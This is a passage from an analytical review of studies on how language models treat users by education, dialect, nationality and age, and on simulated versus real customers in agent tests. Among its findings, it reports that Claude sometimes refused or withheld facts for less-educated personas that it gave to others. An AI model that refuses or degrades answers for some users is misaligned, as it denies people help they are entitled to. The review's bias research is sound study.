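Poole-Dayan and colleagues partly dealt with the confounding in a further experiment, an ablation, which means removing possible causes to see which ones matter. They wrote pairs of biographies that differed in education but had the same hobbies, interests and other details and very similar wording. One pair described Americans and the other Iranians. These are the percentages of correct answers:

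| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.00 | 79.93 | 79.07 | 80.42 | 80.17 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.17 | 95.40 | 96.20 | 96.00 | 95.40 |
| Claude, TruthfulQA | 78.17 | 76.50 | 74.05 | 77.36 | 66.22 |
| Claude, SciQ | 95.60 | 94.10 | 91.70 | 94.80 | 69.30 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.11 | 48.47 | 45.65 | 48.35 | 50.06 |
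| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.70 | 67.44 | 74.27 | 76.98 | 66.03 |

GPT-4 no longer shows a significant difference, so its lower TruthfulQA score in the main comparison probably had more to do with dialect, hobbies or some other detail than with schooling.

Claude's accuracy still drops when the persona is less educated. On SciQ, it is 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian persona than for the highly educated one. That gap is far too large to be chance, and hobbies can't explain it, though refusals may account for some of it. For the American personas, the gap is about 2.4 points on each test.

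Llama 3's results do not fit the paper's title. On SciQ, it scored 67.44% for the highly educated American persona and 74.27% for the less educated one. On TruthfulQA, it scored highest for the less educated Iranian persona.

Llama 3's results also show why researchers should compare biographies with each other as well as with no biography. Let A₀ be the accuracy without a biography, and A_H and A_L the accuracies with the high- and low-education versions. Then

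A_L − A₀ = (A_H − A₀) + (A_L − A_H).

The left side is the drop that a comparison with the control reveals. The first term on the right is the effect of adding a biography even when the person is highly educated. Only the second term is about the difference in schooling. For Llama 3 and the Americans on SciQ, the equation reads

−14.43 = −21.26 + 6.83.

Adding a biography of a highly educated user lowered Llama 3's score by 21 points, and changing the education from high to low raised it by almost 7. The score for users with little schooling was therefore 14 points below the control, a highly significant difference, but comparing it only with the control would wrongly attribute the drop to little schooling. For Claude with Iranian users, the score for those with little schooling was 26.3 points below the control. Almost all of that drop, 25.5 points, came with the change in education, and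 only 0.8 came with adding the biography.

Other research confirms that irrelevant personal details can lower accuracy. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge whose answers do not depend on who is asking. They ran each question with no personal information, with a user profile, with records of earlier conversations, and with both. Supplying a profile consistently lowered accuracy the most.

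The no-biography control is still useful, because scores for two biographies can also differ when one biography raises the score. In another experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues used biographies based on those of real PhD students. With the biography of a male Chinese student, Claude scored 82.19% on TruthfulQA, four points above its score with no biography. If Claude scored lower for a less educated user than for this student, part of the gap would come from that gain.

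Even a well-matched pair is only one pair. The significance tests in the paper compare each biography with the control, so they do not directly test the gap between high and low education. A rough test is possible from the published percentages:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is the number of questions. For Claude and the Americans, this gives about 2.1 on SciQ, just past the usual cut-off of 1.96, and about 1.1 on TruthfulQA. A test that matched the answers question by question would be more sensitive, but it needs the individual answers.

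Such tests also treat the questions as the sample. They show whether Claude would respond differently to these two texts on other questions of the same kind, but not whether it would respond differently to two other texts about people with the same levels of schooling. Llama 3's results suggest that the choice of description matters a great deal. On SciQ, it scored 89.10% and 90.20% with the biographies of two American PhD students, but 67.44% with the highly educated American in the ablation. That gap of more than 21 points is wider than any Llama 3 showed between high and low education in the ablation. A study of schooling would need many biographies for each level and would need to include the differences between them in its estimate of uncertainty.

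The paper's cleanest comparison is between genders, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues made male and female versions of each PhD student's biography by changing only the name. Claude's TruthfulQA score was about two points lower on average for the women, a significant difference. Schooling is harder to isolate because a person's education usually shows in their job, interests and vocabulary, so a biography that changes only the years of schooling may describe few real people.

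### What the result says about real users

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They cite CoMPosT, the caricature measure described above, and concede that their generated biographies are caricatures, which "may exaggerate results". They add that people seldom introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, and that measuring the effect on real users was outside the scope of their work.

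The study shows that three models' responses varied with the user's introduction, widely so in Claude's case for some introductions. Claude also sometimes withheld facts that it had given under other introductions, and this uneven treatment is a real defect. A company could store a description of a user and attach it to every question, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues note in discussing ChatGPT's memory feature. But the study does not show how often people with little schooling receive worse answers, because no such people took part.

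Much of the coverage blurred this distinction. MIT News, the university's own outlet, headlined its announcement "AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users". The text referred more carefully to "users described as having less formal education", but it also reported significant drops "across all three models and both datasets", although GPT-4's drop on SciQ was not significant in the main comparison and was absent for the less educated American in the ablation. NDTV likewise presented the finding as a fact about users in *Artificial intelligence chatbots give lower-quality responses to users with low English proficiency*. Help Net Security was closer to the evidence in *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking*, writing that answers change when users "appear" less educated.

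Like the journalists' reports, the paper's abstract presents results from invented biographies as findings about users. It says that undesirable behaviour occurs more often "for users with lower English proficiency, of lower education status". The reports also described the three models as leading or state-of-the-art, though all were roughly two years old or older by then.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, either with the same biographies or with messages from real people with little schooling. The closest follow-up is *Who's Asking?* (2025), which tested Claude 3 Sonnet and two newer Claude models with personas at different reading levels. Personas with a basic reading level received less accurate answers than those with an advanced one, particularly from the Sonnet models. Overall, differences between personas were much smaller in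 Claude 3.5 Sonnet than in Claude 3 Sonnet, so the problem may have shrunk between versions.

*Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) found the opposite pattern in a drug safety test, which asked ChatGPT-4o and a medical version of Llama 3 to predict adverse events for 25 social and demographic personas. ChatGPT-4o did worse for highly educated personas, and the medical model was substantially less accurate for postgraduates than for people with less education. Together with Llama 3's results in the ablation, this casts doubt on a general rule that models give worse answers to less educated people. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the model, the task and the text of the persona.

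### Real writers and the labels attached to them

Research on non-native English has come closer to testing real users. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 12,000 prompts for ten existing language tasks from 124 people around the world, then compared how well five models answered native and non-native speakers. On questions with an objectively correct answer, GPT-4o scored 94% for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. Differences in the other four models were about as small, and not all were significant. On tasks that involved writing a text, the models did slightly better overall for non-native speakers.

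Labeling the writer a non-native speaker had a much larger effect. When the researchers told Claude 3 Sonnet to respond as if to a non-native speaker, its accuracy for non-native writers fell from 87% to 63%. Accuracy also fell to 63% when they deliberately mislabeled native speakers as non-native, and stayed at 87% when they presented non-native speakers as native. The drop therefore came from the label rather than the writing. Claude answered some of the questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, although the prompts were in English.

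This is probably the best available reason not to read the biography study as a measure of real disadvantage. Claude 3 Sonnet, from the same family as Claude 3 Opus, lost 24 points when given a description of the writer but almost none because of how people actually wrote. The comparison is limited, though, because most participants reported very good English and the researchers required at least a school or university level, so people who struggle with the language were largely missing. The data also don't cover native speakers with little schooling.

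Artificially altered English can produce much larger gaps. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test in standard English. Accuracy fell to 73.7% when the questions imitated the English of French speakers and to 68.8% when they imitated that of Arabic speakers. With typing errors alone, even at the highest rate, it fell only to 80.8%. The tasks differ from those of Reusens and colleagues, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a fall of 12 to 17 points is so much larger than their one-point gap that the imitations may be harder to follow than questions from real second-language writers.

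*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used a model to translate requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots into English at different levels of fluency, then collected answers from 34 open models. Each extra point on a four-point fluency scale was associated with answers that were 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale, depending on the aspect of fluency. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with an improvement of about 0.21 points. The models' answers mirrored the requests' poor organisation and limited vocabulary, but not their spelling mistakes.

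Part of that effect may have little to do with English. At the lowest setting for "content", the translation instructions call for vague or off-topic ideas, and a vague request gets a poorer answer. *StabilityBench* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it represents people with low education by simpler words and shorter sentences. Editors recommend simple words and short sentences to everyone, so a model's response to that style is weak evidence of how it treats people who left school early.

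*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used real conversations instead of invented writing. It placed each of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots before a fixed question about medicine, law, politics, benefits or pay. The people had stated their education, ethnicity, gender and other traits in a survey. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B often gave significantly different answers depending on who had written the conversation. The strongest effects the paper singles out concern age, religion, region, gender and ethnicity, not education.

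Kearney and colleagues' design could answer the question the invented biographies leave open, but it has not done so yet. They measured whether answers were consistent between groups, not whether they were correct. Some participants may also have stated their identity outright, and conversations differ in topic as well as style. To test the effect of schooling, researchers would need questions with known answers and enough writers who had left school early.

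### What German dialect signals to a model

None of this work separates rural identity from schooling. The closest evidence comes from Germany, where more than 40% of people speak a regional dialect and many associate dialect with the countryside. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) examined what models infer about a person from dialect alone.

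Bui and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven dialects, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated the 350 texts into standard German, and a native speaker checked and corrected every translation. Each dialect text and its translation therefore differ only in the variety of German, a control that Jimmy's biography lacks. They tested nine open models and GPT-5 Mini, showing them either a pair of texts by "Writer A" and "Writer B" or just a label for each writer, such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect".

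In the association task, a model received ten adjectives and assigned each to one of the writers. Five described a trait that surveys link to dialect speakers, such as "uneducated", and five described its opposite. Let U_d and E_d be the numbers of "uneducated" and "educated" adjectives that the model gives to the dialect writer, and U_s and E_s the numbers for the standard German writer. The bias score is

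U_d / (U_d + E_d) + E_s / (E_s + U_s) − 1.

If the dialect writer gets four "uneducated" words and one "educated" word, and the other writer gets the reverse, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, 0 means no pattern, and −1 means it always did the opposite. For "uneducated", GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 when given the texts and 0.98 when given the labels.

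In the decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then recommended, for example, which one should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. One rural identity scenario offered homes near skyscrapers or near open fields. The score for this task is the share of stereotypical decisions minus the share of opposite ones. From the texts alone, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 for education and 0.78 for rural identity, meaning it followed the stereotype in about 95% and 89% of cases. With labels, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93 for education and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.89 for rural identity.

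Bui and colleagues checked whether the models simply mistook dialect for bad spelling. They distorted about half the words in the standard German texts by changing letters or by swapping, adding or deleting words. In the association task, real dialect produced a stronger bias than this noise for every trait except friendliness. The difference for "rural" was significant in all the models they compared. The topic of the article made little difference. Larger models usually had stronger biases than smaller ones of the same family.

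The scores measure how reliably a model follows the stereotype, but not how large a difference it assumes between the groups. Suppose that 55% of dialect writers and 45% of standard German writers preferred the countryside. A model that always chose the likelier pairing on this basis would score a perfect 1. For rural homes, such a guess may be reasonable, since dialect speakers are more concentrated outside cities. For education, the research that Bui and colleagues cite mainly concerns how people perceive dialect speakers, not how educated they are. Guessing that dialect writers are less educated is also odd for these texts, because someone who writes encyclopaedia articles in Bavarian is unlikely to be poorly educated. Some of the models' profiles reflected this, describing standard German writers as professors and researchers but dialect writers often as linguists.

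Labels generally had a stronger effect than the dialect. In the decision task, they had the stronger effect in 88% of the 52 significant differences between the two. Earlier work on African American English had found the opposite, with little bias when researchers named the group and much more when they used its dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) argues more broadly that names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels can lead researchers to different conclusions about how a model treats the same group.

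These tests measure what models associate with dialect speakers, not how well models answer them. Evidence from real dialect speakers who used AI agents comes two sections later. The tests suggest that deleting a phrase from Jimmy's biography would not easily separate the effects of rural identity and education. If models respond to Texan spellings as they do to Bavarian, the dialect would still mark him as rural without the "small town" and as uneducated without the "schoolin'". To separate the two effects, researchers would have to write the biographies in standard English and vary place and schooling independently, then add dialect as a third factor.

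## Age: how models write older and younger people

Age is easier to vary on its own than schooling or dialect, because a researcher can do it by changing one phrase in the prompt. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B for 500-word stories "for an older adult", "for a younger adult" or "for a person". The stories covered 22 everyday subjects, including online banking, making friends and current politics. Each model answered each prompt three times, giving 594 stories, 198 for each phrasing.

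These stories are about older people and told by a narrator, so they show how a model depicts a 72-year-old's life but not how it would write as a 72-year-old. Sojib and colleagues also acknowledge that "for" in the prompt is ambiguous, because it could refer to the intended reader. The characters' ages closely followed the prompt, so the models either treated the phrase as a description of the main character or matched the characters' ages to the intended reader's.

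### Young unless the prompt says otherwise

Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read every story without being told which model or prompt had produced it and recorded the main character's age. The median was 23 for "a younger adult", 72 for "an older adult" and 30 for "a person". Only 24% of the stories about "a person" stated an age, so Claude estimated most of the others from details such as jobs and children. The stories that stated an age also had a median of 30, which suggests the estimates are sound.

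Sojib and colleagues express the default as a position between the two named groups:

position = (median for "a person" − median for "younger") / (median for "older" − median for "younger").

A value of 0 means that "a person" is as young as the "younger" characters, and 1 means as old as the "older" ones. The value is (30 − 23) / (72 − 23) = 0.14 using the overall medians and 0.23 when averaged over the 22 subjects, both well below the midpoint. In a comparison of embeddings, the stories about "a person" were also closer to the "younger" stories than to the "older" ones on 21 of the 22 subjects.

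Few characters were middle-aged. In the stories about "a person", only 6% were between 40 and 59. In the other stories, all but two "younger" characters were under 30 and most "older" ones were at least 70, though the contrast between the two words may have made the ages more extreme.

Gemini named 64 of its 66 older characters Arthur, so nearly all of them were men. This is a clear case of flattening. However, Gemini also used the name for 21 characters whose age the prompt didn't specify, some of them young, so the repetition is partly a general tendency in its fiction.

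The study did not compare the models' stories with human-written ones. Human writers asked for a story about career growth might also choose a character of about 26, the models' median age for that subject. The results show that the models favour young adults, but not that they do so more than human writers do.

### Who helps whom

Claude also recorded who solved the story's main problem and who gave the main character substantial help. These are the percentages for younger and older characters:

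| Younger / older characters | Gemini | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 58 / 58 | 48 / 47 | 64 / 33 |
| Helped by another generation | 25 / 41 | 48 / 76 | 19 / 50 |
| Helped by someone of similar age | 31 / 8 | 32 / 0 | 26 / 17 |

Across the three models, a younger person helped in about 55% of the stories about older adults, and someone of similar age helped in only 8%. Most people a 72-year-old meets are younger, which explains some of the first figure without any stereotype. The rarity of helpful friends of the same age is stronger evidence of a stereotype, and GPT-5 wrote no such friends for its older characters.

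Older characters solved the main problem themselves in 46% of stories and younger ones in 57%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Sojib and colleagues rightly grouped the three answers to each prompt in their test, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. A simple test that treated all 396 stories as independent would give a z of about 2.2, which is past the usual cut-off. The whole gap also comes from Llama, so this evidence doesn't show that language models generally write older people as unable to solve their own problems.

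### Benevolent ageism

Hostile ageism treats older people as a burden. Benevolent ageism treats them warmly while assuming they are less capable and need help or protection, whether or not they want it. In one Gemini story, a daughter decides to renovate her father's longtime home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad." The paper takes its title from a Llama story in which Margaret wants a new career "despite her age".

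Sentiment scores can miss this ageism because they measure how positive or negative the language is. "Safety" is a positive word, and Margaret's story is encouraging. But "despite" implies that ambition is surprising in an older woman, and in the other story the daughter makes a decision about her father's home. To find the ageism, a reader has to notice who makes the decisions and what is presented as remarkable.

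Sojib and colleagues did not run a sentiment program on the stories, so they support this part of their argument with reasoning and examples. Their argument is consistent with the earlier finding from *Marked Personas* that none of the top stereotyped words was negative. *Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that model answers without explicit age bias still contained ageist stereotypes. Hong and Choi (2026), in *A comparative study of age-related stereotypes*, found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model both described older adults as having fewer ambitions and goals.

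It is unclear how common such passages are in the 594 stories. The researchers identified the themes by reading a sample, usually one story per prompt from each model, and give no counts. Claude had checked every story for nine age stereotypes, including loneliness and trouble with technology, but the researchers do not analyse those results.

### Speaking as an old person

In *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, Tan and Lee (2025) gave five models 100 social situations, such as an employee asking a supervisor to approve a presentation, and told each model to reply as one of the two people. In some prompts, they described each person as "young", "middle-aged" or "old". They then used the distance between embeddings to measure how much each reply differed from one written with no age given.

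In four of the five models, replies changed most when the speaker was old, and in four they changed least when the speaker was middle-aged. When an old speaker addressed a young one, Gemma-2-9B added "honey", "kid" and "my dear". Tan and Lee call this language patronising and cite 1994 research on older adults who talk down to younger people.

The three expressions come from the three replies that changed most, all from one small model, and the paper gives no count of such words in other replies. Age also did not cause all the rudeness. In the "honey" example, the prompt described the speaker as brutally honest, and the reply written without an age was just as harsh. Some older people do say "honey" to strangers, but no older people answered the same prompts, so the study cannot show whether the model overuses the word.

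The default here is middle-aged, while the stories feature 30-year-olds, perhaps because the tasks differ. A supervisor or a housing adviser is plausibly middle-aged, but the main character of a story about making friends can be any age. "Middle-aged" may also be the descriptor with the fewest associations, so adding it changes little.

*Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) had 17 models assign emotions to images and write short descriptions. With an older persona, the average description grew from 14.0 to 16.1 words, and mentions of the speaker's own age or generation rose from 1.6% to 6.9%. When playing an older person, Gemma-3-27B used the language of memory in 88.0% of its descriptions. That looks like caricature, since the task was to describe a picture, but confirming it would require descriptions by real older people.

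*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested four models by prompting them to answer as typical participants in their 20s or 60s. These personas changed accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points from the neutral prompt and did not reproduce the difference between real age groups. GPT-5.5 did slightly better as a person in their 60s than as one in their 20s (90.0% against 87.5%), the opposite of the human pattern. With only 60 images, that gap is one or two answers and is best read as no effect.

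### A stereotype supplied by the designers

In the studies described so far, the models supplied the stereotypes themselves, but designers can also write them into the instructions. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo, describes an AI agent that operates a phone by tapping and typing. To create training requests for it, vivo's researchers had a language model play eight standard users, each with a prescribed style. The programmer is "Terse and direct", the business professional is "Formal and precise", and the senior citizen is "Rambling / anxious".

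The personas were meant to make synthetic requests sound less like a machine, and varied wording probably helps an agent handle real users. But the passage that defines them cites no data on how older people speak. It also defines the senior citizen by age alone, while most of the others have a job or a role, so no persona represents someone like a terse retired programmer. If researchers later found that the senior requests rambled, they would be seeing the effect of vivo's instruction.

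### What real older people write

For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people in China aged 59 to 84 and collected 249 tasks they wanted a phone agent to do. The researchers gave them no sample instructions to imitate. The requests averaged 15.89 characters, and 78% had fewer than 20. About 12% contained hesitation, repetition or self-correction, and 38% left out details the agent needed. One person said only, "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it."

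This group's requests were mostly short and incomplete, so "rambling" describes them poorly. vivo's sample request for the senior persona is more accurate than the label in one respect, because it mentions "that translation thing" and real participants were often vague too.

Zhan and colleagues did not interview younger people. They compared the older speakers' requests with instructions from an existing test, which averaged 88.09 characters and which its designers wrote to specify complex tasks. The difference shows that the test is unlike real use, but it is weak evidence about age. In another trial, rewriting 100 requests in explicit language raised one agent's successes from 37 to 61. Requests already classed as clear also improved, from 5 successes to 9 out of 18, so the gain cannot come entirely from removing habits peculiar to older speakers.

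The evidence from written questions is more mixed. *Helping the Helper* (Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 technology questions from 27 English speakers aged 60 to 87. The questions ranged from 5 to 223 words, with a median of 65. The researchers classed nine as verbose and 24 as incomplete. This study had no younger group either, and 17 of the 27 participants took part through someone who helped them with technology, so people who manage alone were probably under-represented.

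Sharifi and colleagues then used GPT-4o to create 514 synthetic questions. To avoid ageist stereotypes, they gave it real questions as examples instead of telling it to imitate an "older adult". The synthetic and real questions had similar ratios of different words to total words, a measure of vocabulary (0.858 and 0.842). Two experts on ageing and technology judged 40 of a sample of 50 likely to have come from an older adult.

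This is one of the few direct comparisons between synthetic and real text by older people. The approach is promising, but it does not establish that the synthetic questions represent older people. The researchers fixed the proportions, so 23% of the synthetic questions are verbose, compared with 16% of the real ones. The experts judged whether a question seemed like an older person's, and a stereotyped question can pass that test. Of the four synthetic questions printed in the paper, two mention a grandchild and a third mentions a church meeting. The real questions it prints include one from a woman trying to download a phone statement for her son's expenses and one from another woman who wants to watch wolf videos sideways. Four examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that leaving out the descriptor does not prevent stereotyping.

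Other comparisons are indirect. *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors* (2025) checks Llama 2's paraphrases in the style of different age groups against vocabulary linked to age, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) analyses real users of AI agents by age group. For children, *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* reports that simulated children's language developed with age much as real children's does. Children's language changes quickly and in a fairly regular order, so a model has a much clearer pattern to follow than it does for the difference between 40-year-olds and 70-year-olds.

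### How polishing hides a writer's age

When a model edits a real person's text, it tends to remove signs of age. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict writers' traits from their texts. They then had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rephrase or correct the texts, and reran the classifiers. The meaning stayed much the same, but the predictions became less accurate for every trait, most of all for age.

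For age group, the average F1 score fell from .351 to .260. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a classifier's guesses for a group are right with what share of the group's members it finds. Random guessing scored .244, so the classifiers were only modestly better than chance to begin with, and they lost about 85% of that advantage, or (.351 − .260) / (.351 − .244). They also assigned the rewritten texts to older age groups too often.

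Formality may explain the drift towards older authors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six models handwritten exam answers by three students aged 17, 28 and 45. The models tended to treat formal writing as a sign of maturity, but the 17-year-old had written formally. Three answers are too few to estimate an error rate, but a rewrite that makes everyone more formal would make the writers seem older to a reader who also associates formality with maturity.

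Models probably exaggerate age in some cases and hide it in others because their instructions differ. When a prompt says "old person", age is almost the only fact the model has, so it builds the text around what it associates with old age. When the model is asked to polish a finished text, the instruction usually does not mention age. The model then replaces slang, unusual spellings and loose sentences with its own standard style, which removes some of the features that distinguish younger writers from older ones. None of these studies gave the same writers' texts both treatments, so this explanation is an inference.

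A simple formula shows how polishing can both shrink the difference and make everyone seem older. Let x be the formality of the original text, m the formality of the model's own style, and λ the share of the distance between them that survives:

x′ = m + λ(x − m).

Suppose that younger writers average 4, older writers average 6, m is 9 and λ is 0.25. The rewritten averages are 7.75 and 8.25, so the gap falls from 2 points to 0.5. A classifier trained to label anything above 5 as "older" would label both averages older. A persona prompt might instead produce a 2 for "young" and a 9 for "old", a gap of 7.

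In this example, a classifier trained on the rewritten texts could move its cut-off to 8 and still separate the groups. Sourati and colleagues used classifiers trained on the original texts, so their result shows that the cues those classifiers had learned stopped working. Some information about age may survive in another form. The models they used are also several generations old.

Polishing by a language model can help writers be understood. When GPT-4o rephrased the questions in Sharifi and colleagues' collection, the share that younger adults said they understood rose from 65.8% to 93.7%, though the test included only rewrites that experts had judged correct. But the same editing is a problem for research that compares personas with real people. If older participants use a chatbot to tidy their answers, the edited text will show fewer signs of age than their own writing would, and an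 accurate persona could look exaggerated beside it.

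## Simulated customers compared with real customers

*Lost in Simulation*, from January 2026, compared an AI agent's success rate in sorting out shopping orders with real people to its success rate with a simulated customer. The agent was a chatbot that could also look up records and change them. The people were speakers of two American dialects, in three age bands.

The study used the retail part of tau-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents. The customer, normally played by a language model, receives written instructions, such as to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and the agent has to carry out the request within the shop's rules. A program then checks whether the shop's database matches exactly what the test's designers specified and whether the agent's replies contain any information the customer was meant to get. The agent succeeds only if it passes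 both checks.

The researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by the number of successful runs, from zero to five. They picked three tasks from each level, 18 in all. Real participants then played the customer, with GPT-4o still as the agent. Each person did four tasks, two from the harder half and two from the easier half.

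Each group had about 40 people. The American groups were White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), each split into three age bands. The participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34.

The simulated customer had no demographic persona. The researchers even removed names and personality hints from tau-bench's instructions, so GPT-4o played someone like "User b63" with a ZIP code and a request. The study therefore shows how well one default customer stands in for different groups, but not whether a persona with a dialect or an age would do better. The work with invented biographies of users with little schooling did vary the persona, but it involved no real users.

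### Working out the calibration error

The study calculates calibration error with the formula

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|, summed over the difficulty levels,

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with humans at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with the simulated customer, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level.

At the hardest level, the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. At the fourth level, the figures were 60% and 39.0%. If these were the only two levels and had equal weight, the calibration error would be

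½ × 30.8 + ½ × 21.0 = 25.9 points.

The average success rates would be much closer, at 30% and 34.9%, because the simulation underestimated success at one level and overestimated it at the other. The calibration error uses absolute differences, so these errors don't cancel. Over all six levels, it was 15.1 points for Americans.

Even a perfect simulator would not have scored zero, because the researchers used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which puts the task in the 0% level. Real customers would then appear to do better than simulated customers even if both did equally well.

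The small sample adds more error. Forty people produce about 27 conversations per level, so chance alone would typically move each success rate by 7 or 8 points. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, a larger tau-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, batches of real people differed from one another by 8.1 points on a similar measure. Comparisons between groups of equal size are safer than the absolute figures, because the tasks and simulated results were the same for every group.

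### Unequal results by dialect and age

These are the results for the American participants:

| Age | Success rate, SAE (%) | Success rate, AAVE (%) | Calibration error, SAE | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2 | 41.0 | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2 | 39.9 | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1 | 33.4 | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6 | 39.4 | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The agent was 11.2 points less successful with AAVE speakers, and the simulated customer predicted the agent's results less accurately for them. The difference in success remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001).

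The simulated customer's average success rate is 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. That is close to the SAE speakers' 50.6% but 10.6 points above the AAVE speakers' 39.4%. With roughly equal weights, the calibration error cannot be smaller than the difference between the averages, so this overestimate alone accounts for about half of the 20.3-point calibration error for AAVE speakers. A single simulated customer will misrepresent any group that the agent serves unusually badly, even if its messages resemble that group's.

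The two groups wrote very similarly by the study's measures, which cover length, questions and politeness but not dialect features. SAE speakers averaged 12.6 words per turn and AAVE speakers 12.4, and both were polite in just under 20% of turns. But the agent took a correct action with wrong details in 39.0% of AAVE speakers' conversations, compared with 25.2% of SAE speakers' conversations. All the AAVE speakers in the analysis were Black and all the SAE speakers were White, so the study cannot show that dialect caused the gap.

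The researchers read 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with the simulated customer. They attributed the failure to the customer alone in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones, and to the agent alone in 24.5% and 48.9%. A developer who relied on the simulation would therefore get the wrong idea of what to fix. The human participants were playing a role, so a group that misread the instructions more often would appear to get worse service.

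The dialect gap in success rates grows with age, from 8.2 points in the youngest band to 12.3 in the middle band and 18.7 in the oldest. The gap in calibration error, however, is largest in the middle band, at 10.3 points. The published tests compare the dialects within an age band and do not test whether the gap grows with age, although the paper's abstract describes the disparities as "compounding significantly with age".

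The evidence that the gap grows is weak, because the researchers could recruit only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over, who completed about 88 conversations. If every conversation is treated as independent, the increase from 8.2 to 18.7 points has a standard error of roughly 8 points, so it could easily be chance. The evidence for a gap within the oldest band is stronger (p = 0.001).

Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates were 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and none of the differences was significant. Indian participants' average success rate was only 3.8 points below the simulated customer's, but their calibration error was 18.9, the same as for young AAVE speakers. Most of this error therefore comes from overestimates at some levels and underestimates at others.

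All these figures come from one agent, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers chose because it predates tau-bench and so cannot have seen the tasks in training. That model is now old, and a current agent might treat the groups more equally or less equally.

### The choice of simulator changes the score

In a separate experiment, the researchers kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. They ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each model. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer in its tests could mistake the 8.9-point difference for an improvement in its agent. Sonnet 4.5 may play a clearer customer, but the tasks may also have been in its training data.

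On retail and airline tasks, Zhou and colleagues' agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. The agent succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models played the customer than it did with people, which suggests that these models are easier customers.

In both studies, "success" means passing tau-bench's automatic check. When Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed their task, participants said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. Some participants may have missed an error in a database they could not see. Even so, a simulator with a low calibration error predicts the result of the check, which is not the same as customer satisfaction.

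### How simulated customers write

In *Lost in Simulation*, the simulated customer used expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of its turns, compared with 19.9% for real customers. It asked questions in 18.8% of turns, compared with 9.8%. Its turns averaged 13.4 words, about as long as people's. But Zhou and colleagues found that turns of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's turns and only 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

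In one example, a real participant and a customer simulated by GPT-4o both wanted to return an air purifier. The agent asked each for a name and ZIP code, plus the order number if available. The participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273" and added that it did not remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, while the participant took eight. An agent tested only with GPT-4o rarely has to draw information out of a customer.

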